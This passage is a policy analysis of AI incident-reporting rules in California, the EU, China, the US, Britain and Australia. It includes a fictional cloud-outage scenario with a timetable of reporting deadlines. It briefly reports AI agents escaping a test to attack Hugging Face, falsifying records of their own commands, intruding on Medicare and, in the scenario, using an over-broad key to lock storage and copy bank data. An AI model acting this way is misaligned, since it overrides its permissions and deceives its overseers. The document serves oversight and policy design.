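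The fourth condition is a closer case. The law excludes some safety tests from this condition alone, and only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. KQED nonetheless writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the reporting rules similarly. METR later reported that agents had falsified some records of their own commands, but only on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke. Cal OES could still reasonably answer that this falsification was small in scale and did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe, though that answer is contestable.

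Mission Local also quotes a later statement from the office that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. With a threshold this high, a lack of reports to Cal OES could mean that companies are careful, that they are not reporting incidents they should, or that no incident has qualified.

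According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects employees responsible for safety from retaliation if they warn certain authorities of a specific and substantial danger to the public, but it doesn't require the company itself to report such a danger to Cal OES. It does require developers with revenue above $500 million to send Cal OES, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries may help the state notice a danger that builds up over a year, but not one that develops over a weekend.

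State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill and has since called for strengthening SB 53.

### New York, Illinois and China

New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to report it to the state, compared with 15 days in California. Fines under the New York law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois Senate Bill 315 also addresses incident reporting.

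In China, Article 14 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the competent authorities. The provider must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. Article 14 might well have covered the spying campaign that Anthropic found in 2025, if the service had been Chinese. It may not cover an agent that escapes from a test, because the measures do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. Like the European rules, the measures therefore leave it unclear whether companies must report incidents during development, although China's general rules on cyber incidents may cover some of them.

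| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | China, 2023 interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | Illegal content or illegal use |
| Recipient | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Cal OES; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | Competent authorities |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | No number of days |
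| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from the public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Officials must protect business and state secrets |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum of 3 per cent is $600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. California's fine applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

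### The US federal position

Congress has passed no reporting law for AI developers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that finds alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the event also involves a data breach, investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule. A pending bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

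In the meantime, President Trump has given the task to the Super Intelligence Force. On 4 October 2026 he named four officials to lead it, but it has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its first action followed the news that an Anthropic model had filed visa applications with the State Department. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force told companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately, and calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over them. In their statement, the leaders warned that they would not tolerate companies that reported late, did too little to fix the problem or avoided responsibility for it. The task force has no law under which to punish a company that disobeys the statement, although it reads like an order.

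The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. If the count began that day, the period would end in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Two days later, the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, indicated that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk.

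The voluntary guidance that federal agencies published on 16 October already gives developers channels for reporting to three of them: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It invites reports of near misses as well as control incidents, and asks companies to keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause before restarting a system.

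The two federal efforts differ in which incidents they cover. Hoefer explains that the guidance does not count an event as a control incident if an adversary directed the model, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it read. Michael's system is meant to include jailbreaks, which outsiders usually cause. In the first hours of an emergency, a company may not know whether anyone was steering its agent, so a single form that accepted "cause unknown" would be more useful than two categories that depend on the cause.

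On 3 December, task force members met six companies that had signed September's White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. None of the milestones CNA lists concerns telling the government or anyone else about an incident, though better controls might prevent some incidents and an auditor might notice others.

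### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research institute GovAI, notes that several jurisdictions already require incident reports. Yet the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. Kara concludes that the rules have important gaps and makes seven recommendations.

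Two of them would expand what companies must report. One would add near misses, and the other would add incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together they would probably have required OpenAI to report the alarm of 27 June. The second would change more in Europe than in California, where the law already covers internal use but requires a certain amount of harm before an incident must be reported.

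Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU rules do not require. OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood Research review the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reports that the reviewers agreed at the company's request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Under Kara's proposal, developers would also have to make plans to correct failures, with someone checking that they carried them out, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

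Two other proposals call for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something and for rules on which data developers must preserve. The RubyGems case supports both, since outside researchers and OpenAI still disagree about what the agents were trying to do there. The remaining recommendation is to pilot *safe harbours*, rules that protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports in good faith.

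A wider reporting trigger will not by itself help with incidents nobody has noticed, like the Medicare intrusion in its first weeks. Better attribution might help, because a victim that could identify the agent would know whom to call. None of the seven recommendations covers passing a report to another government.

### Can the recipient warn other countries?

The EU has the clearest legal route for sharing warnings across borders. Developers can report to the AI Office and to national authorities, so a warning may reach other member states without any special agreement. Article 78 of the AI Act also allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have concluded an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Officials would have to negotiate that arrangement before an emergency,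 because they could not do so during one.

In California, Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients. Before sending a report, the officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A Californian report could therefore reach the Chinese government only if the state chose to send it to the federal government, which then chose to pass it on through its new channel. The developer may already have taken 15 days to report the incident to the state.

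SB 53 could take Cal OES out of this chain, because it lets the office accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of a state report. The federal reporting standards must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and the document must be intended to deal with catastrophic risk. If Michael's process eventually met that test, developers could report to the federal government alone. Public descriptions of his process cover warnings to the US government and do not mention forwarding them abroad. In China, Article 14 likewise requires a report to the competent authorities but not to anyone else.

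None of these laws requires the authority that receives a report to warn countries outside its jurisdiction. Article 55 comes closest to a cross-border alert duty because it requires American developers to report to a European authority without going through the US government.

Australia may follow that example. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review prompted by the OpenAI case, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian's reporting. One is to consider requiring companies to report AI security incidents to the authorities within a set time. Albanese also promised a new AI safety regulator, which could give developers a better contact than a public mailbox.

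## What happens when one incident falls under several reporting deadlines?

The AI laws do not cover cloud providers that only host models, but general cyber-incident rules do. An AI agent that locks a hospital out of its records can trigger those rules, even though legislators wrote them mostly with hackers and power cuts in mind. Each country has its own version, so a company operating in several may have to write several reports while its engineers are still trying to stop the agent.

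### Seven sets of rules

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | Cloud providers, data centres and many other businesses | Reasonable certainty that a significant incident has occurred | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month after that |
| EU: DORA | Banks and other financial firms | Classifying the incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first; final report a month later |
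| EU: GDPR | The organisation that decides how personal data is used | Awareness of a data breach | 72 hours | In phases, as facts emerge |
| US: CIRCIA (not yet final) | Critical-infrastructure companies | Reasonable belief that a serious incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Promptly, when important facts change |
| India: CERT-In directions | Companies, data centres and government bodies | Noticing an incident or hearing of one | 6 hours | No fixed deadline |
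| China: incident-reporting measures | Anyone running a network in China | Awareness of the incident | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Remaining facts promptly; summary within 30 days of closing the case |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the incident and its impact | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | Written record if the first report was by phone |

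Article 23 of NIS2, on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires companies to report in stages. In the early warning, the company must state, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces that would help others recognise the same intrusion. The final report gives the likely root cause. The authority should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, with advice on containing the damage if the company wants it. According to *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, reporting should not take staff away from handling the incident.

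A separate regulation, also on EUR-Lex, defines a "significant" incident for cloud providers. An outage counts if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if it is partly unavailable for more than an hour and this affects over 5 per cent of its EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is fewer. A direct loss of €500,000 also counts for a large provider, as does a suspected malicious compromise of customers' data of any size. These thresholds are far lower than those in California's AI law, so an AI agent could cause an incident that its cloud provider must report but its developer need not.

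India's six-hour limit dates from April 2022. Companies previously had "a reasonable time" to report, according to Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours*. The directions that set the limit list 20 types of reportable incident, including separate entries for suspicious activity affecting cloud systems and AI systems.

China's measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, exempt incidents in the lowest of four grades from reporting. An ordinary company has to report if, for example, direct losses exceed 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), a leak exposes the personal information of more than 1 million people, or the incident disrupts daily life for more than 100,000, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. The measures also set deadlines for officials, according to the regulator's explanation in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*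 (2025). When a grave incident hits critical infrastructure, the authority that receives the report has half an hour to inform the national regulator and the police ministry, so both could know within 90 minutes of the operator noticing the incident.

The United States has no equivalent yet. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and expected a final rule by autumn 2025. In the spring of 2026, a lapse in funding forced CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to postpone its public consultations until June. The agency then hoped to publish the rule in September. Early that month, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the rule might finally be taking shape. Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026) still described it as unfinished on 21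 September.

### One agent, four countries

Suppose Larkspur, a fictional American cloud provider, hosts a software company whose AI agent cleans up customers' storage to save money. At 2 a.m. UTC on a Tuesday in January, the agent finds an access key with far broader permissions than anyone intended. To free up space, it locks thousands of storage volumes, many belonging to others who aren't the software company's customers. The software company also uses the agent in China, where a licensed local partner runs Larkspur's data centres.

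The customers who lose access include a bank in Frankfurt, a freight company in Pune, a hospital group in Brisbane and a parcel company in Suzhou. The freight company phones Larkspur's support desk an hour after the agent starts. By hour 3, Larkspur's engineers in Seattle are reasonably sure they have a serious incident, and an hour later they learn that the hospital cannot open its patient records. At hour 30, they discover the agent also copied files about 40,000 of the bank's customers to a server outside Larkspur, and they tell the bank.

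| Due (hours after the start) | Who files | Recipient | How the deadline arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Parcel company | Internet regulator of Jiangsu province | 4 hours from noticing, at hour 2 |
| 7 | Larkspur | CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team | 6 hours from the phone call, at hour 1 |
| 10 | Bank | BaFin, the German financial supervisor | 4 hours from classifying the incident as major, at hour 6 |
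| 16 | Larkspur, by phone | Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours from learning about the hospital, at hour 4 |
| 27 | Larkspur: early warning | Irish cybersecurity authority | 24 hours from reasonable certainty, at hour 3 |
| 75 | Larkspur: notification | Irish cybersecurity authority | 72 hours from hour 3 |
| 75 | Larkspur | CISA, if the CIRCIA rule were in force | 72 hours from reasonable belief, at hour 3 |
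| 82 | Bank: intermediate report | BaFin | 72 hours after its first report |
| 100 | Larkspur: written record | Australian Signals Directorate | 84 hours after the phone report |
| 102 | Bank | Data protection authority of Hesse | 72 hours from learning of the copying, at hour 30 |
| About one month | Larkspur, bank and parcel company: final reports | Irish authority, BaFin and Jiangsu regulator | A month after the previous report in the EU; 30 days after closing the case in China |

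The timetable leaves out several possible filings. The hospital and the software company may have their own reporting duties, and the developer of the underlying model may have to report to the EU AI Office. Larkspur's lawyers will also be considering what to tell investors. If the parcel company counted as critical infrastructure, its first report would be due at hour 3.

Larkspur's European report goes to Ireland, although the bank is in Germany. Under Article 26 of NIS2, a cloud provider falls under the jurisdiction of the country where it mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. If it takes them outside the EU, jurisdiction belongs to the country where it carries out its cybersecurity operations, and Larkspur runs those from Dublin. The Irish authority must inform other affected member states and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, where appropriate. The German government should therefore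 hear from the Irish authority as well as from the bank.

By hour 27, three companies have filed five reports with authorities in five countries, but none has gone to Larkspur's home government. These rules don't require the Indian, Chinese and Australian authorities to share their reports with one another. CERT-In knows about the problem at a freight company and the regulator in Jiangsu knows about the one with parcels, but they may not realise that the same agent caused both.

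### When does a company "know"?

The Indian deadline is early partly because a customer's phone call can start the six-hour period. A lawyer might argue that a customer who complains about a frozen screen has reported a fault, not a cyber incident, and that the six hours begin only when Larkspur understands the cause, but few companies would want to rely on that argument.

European law gives the company more time to decide whether a significant incident has occurred. The regulation on cloud providers treats a company as "aware" of the incident only once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain. The company must carry out the assessment "in a timely manner", but the regulation sets no limit in hours. The reporting deadline therefore starts later for a company that investigates slowly.

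DORA, the EU's rulebook for financial firms' computer systems, limits that delay. A bank must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of first becoming aware of it (Springlex, *Time limits for the initial notification*, 2025). If it recognises the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that point. EU officials wanted DORA's limits to match those of NIS2 as far as possible, according to the recitals in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* (2025), but the two sets of limits still start at different moments.

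Larkspur's choice between Australia's 12-hour and 72-hour limits depends on whether the agent has materially disrupted an essential service. Larkspur can see that the storage is locked, but only the hospital knows whether its doctors can manage without it, so Larkspur has to guess if it can't reach anyone there.

The bank has a different problem with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It counts its 72 hours from hour 30, when it learned that the agent had copied files. But European data protection authorities also treat losing access to personal data as a breach, if it puts people at risk. On that view, the 72 hours may have started when the bank noticed the outage at hour 1, and a report filed at hour 102, the deadline by the bank's count, would be 29 hours late.

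### Answers that do not match

The companies also have to count different groups of people. For NIS2, Larkspur counts customers in the EU together with the people who use the service through them, and if it can't work out the number, it uses its highest estimate. For the GDPR, the bank counts the people whose data the agent exposed. For China, the parcel company considers how many residents have lost a service they use in daily life. On the same morning the three could correctly report 2 million, 40,000 and 150,000 people affected, and an official comparing the forms would need to know why the figures differ.

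The cause is harder to report, because NIS2's early warning must say, where applicable, whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The agent used a key that nobody meant it to have, without its owner's knowledge, but it was not trying to hurt anyone. Australia's law concerns "unauthorised" access or interference, which describes the agent fairly well. According to Lawrbit's *Panoramic Switch to 6 Hours Reporting of Cyber Incidents*, the Indian list refers to "malicious/ suspicious" activity affecting cloud systems. China's definition avoids the difficulty because it includes software defects and human error as well as attacks. Larkspur might honestly call the event suspicious in India, unauthorised in Australia and not malicious in Ireland.

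China's form instead creates a timing problem. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that a company short of facts may begin by reporting only the affected system and the basic details of the incident. Those details include the incident's severity, which depends partly on money lost and people affected. A parcel company can hardly know either figure with confidence four hours into an outage.

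Neither NIS2's early warning nor the Chinese list includes a question on whether an AI system was acting without instructions. In an AI emergency, a yes may be the most useful fact in the incident report, because the recipient would know to look for a runaway program and ask who can switch it off.

### Early reports that turn out to be wrong

At hour 6, the parcel company reports a storage fault, because Larkspur's partner has told it that was the cause. At hour 7, Larkspur's engineers know the key was misused but have not yet found the agent behind it, so they tell CERT-In that they suspect an intruder. By hour 27 they have found the agent, and they tell the Irish authority that they do not suspect a malicious act. Each report fairly reflects what its sender knew at the time. But three governments now have three different causes for the same event, and officials in New Delhi may be looking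 for a foreign hacker when an agent misused the key.

Staged reporting helps only if corrections reach everyone who received the first version. Under NIS2, Larkspur must update its early warning in the 72-hour notification if the facts have changed. China's measures require prompt reports of important new developments. English versions of the measures differ on how soon a company must add items missing from its first report. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives 24 hours, while Zhong Lun says only that the company must add them in a timely manner. The Indian directions set no deadline for a second report, so the mistaken warning about an intruder could remain on file in India, which received it first, unless Larkspur sends a correction.

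The consequences of an error vary too. Under NIS2, the mere act of notifying must not increase a company's liability. In China, a company that reports in time and limits the damage may escape punishment, but a false or misleading report that leads to serious harm brings heavier penalties, which can also apply to the staff responsible. This gives a manager in China with incomplete information good reason to write as little as possible.

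A better first report would separate what the company has confirmed, what it suspects and what it has not yet checked. If OpenAI's first email to Services Australia had done this, the agency might have read the mistaken reassurance about credentials as provisional.

Article 30 of NIS2 also lets any organisation, even one the directive does not otherwise cover, voluntarily report a near miss without taking on extra obligations. An AI developer could use this route to warn a European government about an agent that nearly escaped, without first determining whether the AI Act required a report.

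### Attempts at a common form

In the United States, Congress foresaw some of this duplication. CIRCIA set up a Cyber Incident Reporting Council, and a 2023 Department of Homeland Security report on the council's work listed 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. The report recommended a shared definition of a reportable incident, a standard 72-hour deadline and a model form. CIRCIA also lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has sent substantially similar information to another agency on a similar timetable and the two agencies have an agreement to share it.

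Companies and trade groups complained that CISA's proposed incident reporting rule did little to align with other federal rules, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). They also feared that its broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with trivial reports. The proposal would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. The second complaint matters to anyone designing an alert system, because an agency that receives thousands of minor reports may miss one about a runaway AI agent.

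The European Commission proposed a more ambitious remedy in November 2025. ENISA would run a single online entry point where companies could file reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and two other laws, and the system would pass each report to the right authorities. In the Larkspur example, two companies could use it for seven filings. The Commission also proposed requiring a data breach report only when the risk to people is high, and allowing 96 hours instead of 72 to file it. The longer limit would move the bank's deadline from hour 102 to hour 126.

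The entry point would spare companies from searching for the right portal during an incident, and it could help officials see that several reports concern the same event. But the laws would keep their separate triggers and most of their separate deadlines. The Commission's list also omits the AI Act, so the model's developer would still have to report to the AI Office separately. Makers of software and connected devices already have their own shared platform. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report severe security incidents through it, with the first report due within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing.

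Only the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, has produced a form meant to work worldwide. Its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), published in April 2025, gives financial firms a common set of machine-readable fields and definitions for reporting an operational incident to their supervisors, from the first notice to the closing report. Supervisors decide whether to adopt FIRE and can leave out the optional fields.

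FIRE does not specify when a firm must report, what counts as serious, or whether a supervisor should pass the report to another country. In the example, only the bank could use it. But the United States, China, India, Australia and Germany are all members of the Board. This suggests that governments can agree on the contents of an incident report even when they can't agree on deadlines. An AI version would need extra fields for which model was involved, whether it is still running, and who can stop it.

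## Does critical-infrastructure status bring AI firms and data centres into government alerting?

Larkspur faced several of its deadlines because governments treat certain services as *critical infrastructure*, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking whose failure would endanger lives or the economy. Besides a duty to report, the status usually requires an operator to register with a regulator, give it contact details and meet security standards. The operator can expect official help in a crisis, sometimes including secret briefings on threats, and some governments can order it to act. For an AI emergency channel, the contact details may be the most useful part. OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat in a public mailbox for almost 36 hours because the company had no better address, or did not use one.

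By December 2026, Australia, the EU, the United States and Britain had all extended some form of critical-infrastructure status to data centres or cloud providers. None of them appears to have extended it to AI developers as a group.

### Australia, the EU and the United States

Australia has the strongest powers over operators. "Data storage or processing" is one of 11 sectors in its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, and a cloud provider comes under the Act if it handles important data for a government or another critical operator. The Brisbane hospital brought Larkspur under the Act in this way. Providers under the Act put their ownership and operating details on a government register and keep a plan for managing risks. In a serious cyber incident, the home affairs minister can authorise officials to demand information or order the company to take a particular step. If the company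 can't or won't deal with the problem, staff of the Australian Signals Directorate may work on its systems, but only if the prime minister and defence minister agree.

These powers would have done little in the Medicare case, because OpenAI did not run the portal or store its data. The Act does not cover a company merely because its model broke into a system.

In the EU, most cloud and data-centre operators of medium size or larger fall under NIS2 automatically. They must give their national authority an address, an e-mail, telephone numbers and a list of the member states they serve, and providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. ENISA keeps these details in a register that officials in other member states can consult. The register is close to a directory of contact points, although the directive does not require operators to staff those contacts at night. Regulators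 can also issue binding instructions to operators whose security is inadequate.

Suppliers to banks face further supervision under DORA. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and demand information from them. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using a supplier that ignores the supervisors' recommendations. Banks remain responsible for reporting incidents. Supervisors choose suppliers partly by how many financial firms depend on them and how hard they would be to replace, so a frontier developer could join the list if enough banks came to rely heavily on its models.

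The United States recognises 16 critical sectors. Information technology is one of them, but neither AI nor data centres have their own sector. Critical-infrastructure status mostly gives a company a place on voluntary councils and a federal agency to deal with, but that agency has no general power to give the company orders. In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that set out safety roles for cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators, including clear ways for cloud providers to report suspicious activity.

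On 12 November 2026, members of the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. At the same meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. It helps that one body is working on both, because after an AI failure in a power grid, the utility and the developer would each hold part of the evidence. Scott Kupor, another vice chair, said in October that developers must notify the government when problems arise, but that he would rely partly on existing laws, such as product liability law, to hold them accountable, according to MeriTalk.

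A House bill would let the homeland security secretary slow or shut down an AI model, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. This power would not depend on critical-infrastructure status. The possible triggers include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, an attempt by the model to evade a shutdown order, and a loss of control. The Hugging Face attack might well have met the loss-of-control trigger.

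### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The declaration created no legal duties, but the government promised operators a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and better coordination with the emergency services.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend regulations from 2018, which already apply to cloud providers and to essential services such as energy and health, to data centres. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise these data centres. One megawatt runs about eight racks of the AI hardware that Nvidia sold in 2025, so any site that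 could train a frontier model would be far above either limit. The Bill was not yet law on 30 November 2026, but the government still planned to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

Ministers first resisted any special treatment of AI. In a committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a minister called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and argued that singling out AI in its reporting rules would give undue priority to one source of risk. Members of both houses disagreed. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and could have challenged a shutdown order in the High Court.

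Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. The government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This was a reasonable objection, since a switch in a British data centre has no effect on a model running in Virginia. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the related argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. The exercises in Sobel's proposal would have been useful even without the switch, because operators and officials would have practised contacting each other.

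In August, the government proposed a more indirect form of control, under which ministers could order essential services to add safeguards around a risky supplier, phase it out or stop buying from it, according to IT Pro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. The proposal was aimed at companies with links to hostile states, but the power could presumably cover AI models too. By September, ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

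After the Hugging Face incident, the government changed its position on AI. On 12 October it announced that it would look at strengthening the Bill and at ways to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The NCSC and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, were already working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. A week after the announcement, the government tabled an amendment on AI.

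Commentators disagree about how far the amendment goes. Elle Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that officials would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Jack Miller, who works at the security company HelmGuard and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, argues in *Cyber security* that the clause is too weak. He says the government may gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had, and that reporting of near misses would remain voluntary, if it happened at all.

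Both may be right. Inspections and tests gather information, but officials could have strong powers that they can use only after something has gone wrong. Those powers would help them investigate an emergency but would not by themselves give them early warning. When MPs debated the Bill in late November, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would catch, and he said he might have to write to her.

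| | AI-related companies covered | Who holds their details | Power to give orders | Duty to warn other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Cloud and data firms serving governments or critical operators | Home Affairs department | Yes, and officials may step in | None |
| EU | Cloud and data-centre operators; critical suppliers to banks | National authorities and ENISA | Yes, binding instructions | Affected member states, where appropriate |
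| United States | IT companies, mostly on a voluntary basis | CISA, for companies that take part | No general power | None |
| UK, if the Bill passes | Data centres, cloud and IT service firms; designated suppliers | Ofcom, for data centres | Yes, where national security is at risk | None |

### The tenant and the model in the grid

A developer might train its next model in a British data centre owned by another company. Under the Bill, the data centre's owner would register with Ofcom and the cloud provider would answer to its own regulator, but the developer, as their customer, would not have to register with anyone. The owner sees little beyond electricity, cooling and visitors. An agent can attack a company on another continent without affecting any of these, so the owner might report a fire within hours but never learn of the attack.

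A model inside a power grid raises the opposite problem, because the user is regulated. Suppose a network operator lets an AI agent decide which lines to take out of service for repairs, and the agent cuts off 200,000 homes. The operator must report the power cut and knows what the agent did, but may not know that three other utilities run the same version. The developer could find that out in minutes if someone told it that its model had caused the power cut.

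The Bill could bring that developer in by letting regulators designate companies as "critical suppliers" to essential services. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the government's examples, which are firms that supply diagnostics to the National Health Service (NHS) or chemicals to water companies. Smith thinks that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, the model and its developer could both come within scope as a critical supplier, even if the model's weights are public. Designating the developer of a public-weight model would be awkward, because the developer could not switch off a utility's own copy.

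European law may instead cover some AI developers as cloud providers. NIS2's definition of cloud computing includes software that customers use over the internet, so it could arguably cover a developer that sells access to its models. The developer would then have to report serious failures of that service, but an agent escaping from an internal test would not clearly count as one.

### Should governments designate developers?

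The case for designation is that essential services depend on outside suppliers. When the government introduced the Bill, it cited the cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the NHS. According to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the attack led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost the public an estimated £32.7 million. That attack hit one supplier to one health service, but a fault in a widely used AI model could affect hospitals, banks and utilities on the same day. A minister also told the Lords that the Bill covers firms that manage other companies' IT because they "have deep access into their customers' systems", according to Westminster Brief. An AI agent with permission to change a utility's settings has similar access.

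Designation would also put the people who can stop a model in touch with the officials responsible for hospitals or the power grid. For an emergency channel, this is the most important argument for designation.

The costs of designation would be hardest on small companies. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, which is an eighth of the workforce at a 40-person start-up but a tiny share at a large developer. Hospitals and utilities might also prefer suppliers that already have official status, which would strengthen the biggest firms. Regulators could avoid part of the problem by designating only developers on which many essential services depend.

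Smith worries more about losing access to models. Britain has no general-purpose developer that rivals the American and Chinese ones, and she cites GovAI research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction. But the AI clause was not in force when GovAI counted those delays, so other rules or commercial choices must explain the British figure, which is therefore weak evidence of what designation would add. She is still right that a developer could respond to a burdensome British rule by releasing its models in Britain late or not at all.

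Others fear state control, because a minister who can direct a developer in an emergency might do so for other reasons, and partly in secret. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) shows that the safeguards were unsettled. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked whether Parliament could scrutinise even directions redacted for national security. The minister said yes, then sent a letter that, in Spencer's words, "states something slightly different". Governments can sometimes exert this kind of control without designation. NDTV Profit reports that the Trump administration blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

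Developers would also face a practical problem. If a model failed in a hospital, a waterworks and a power station at once, its developer would have to work out which regulator to call first. Twelve regulators enforce the existing British rules, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, and several could designate the same supplier, though they would have to coordinate. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, but the government has rejected having a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

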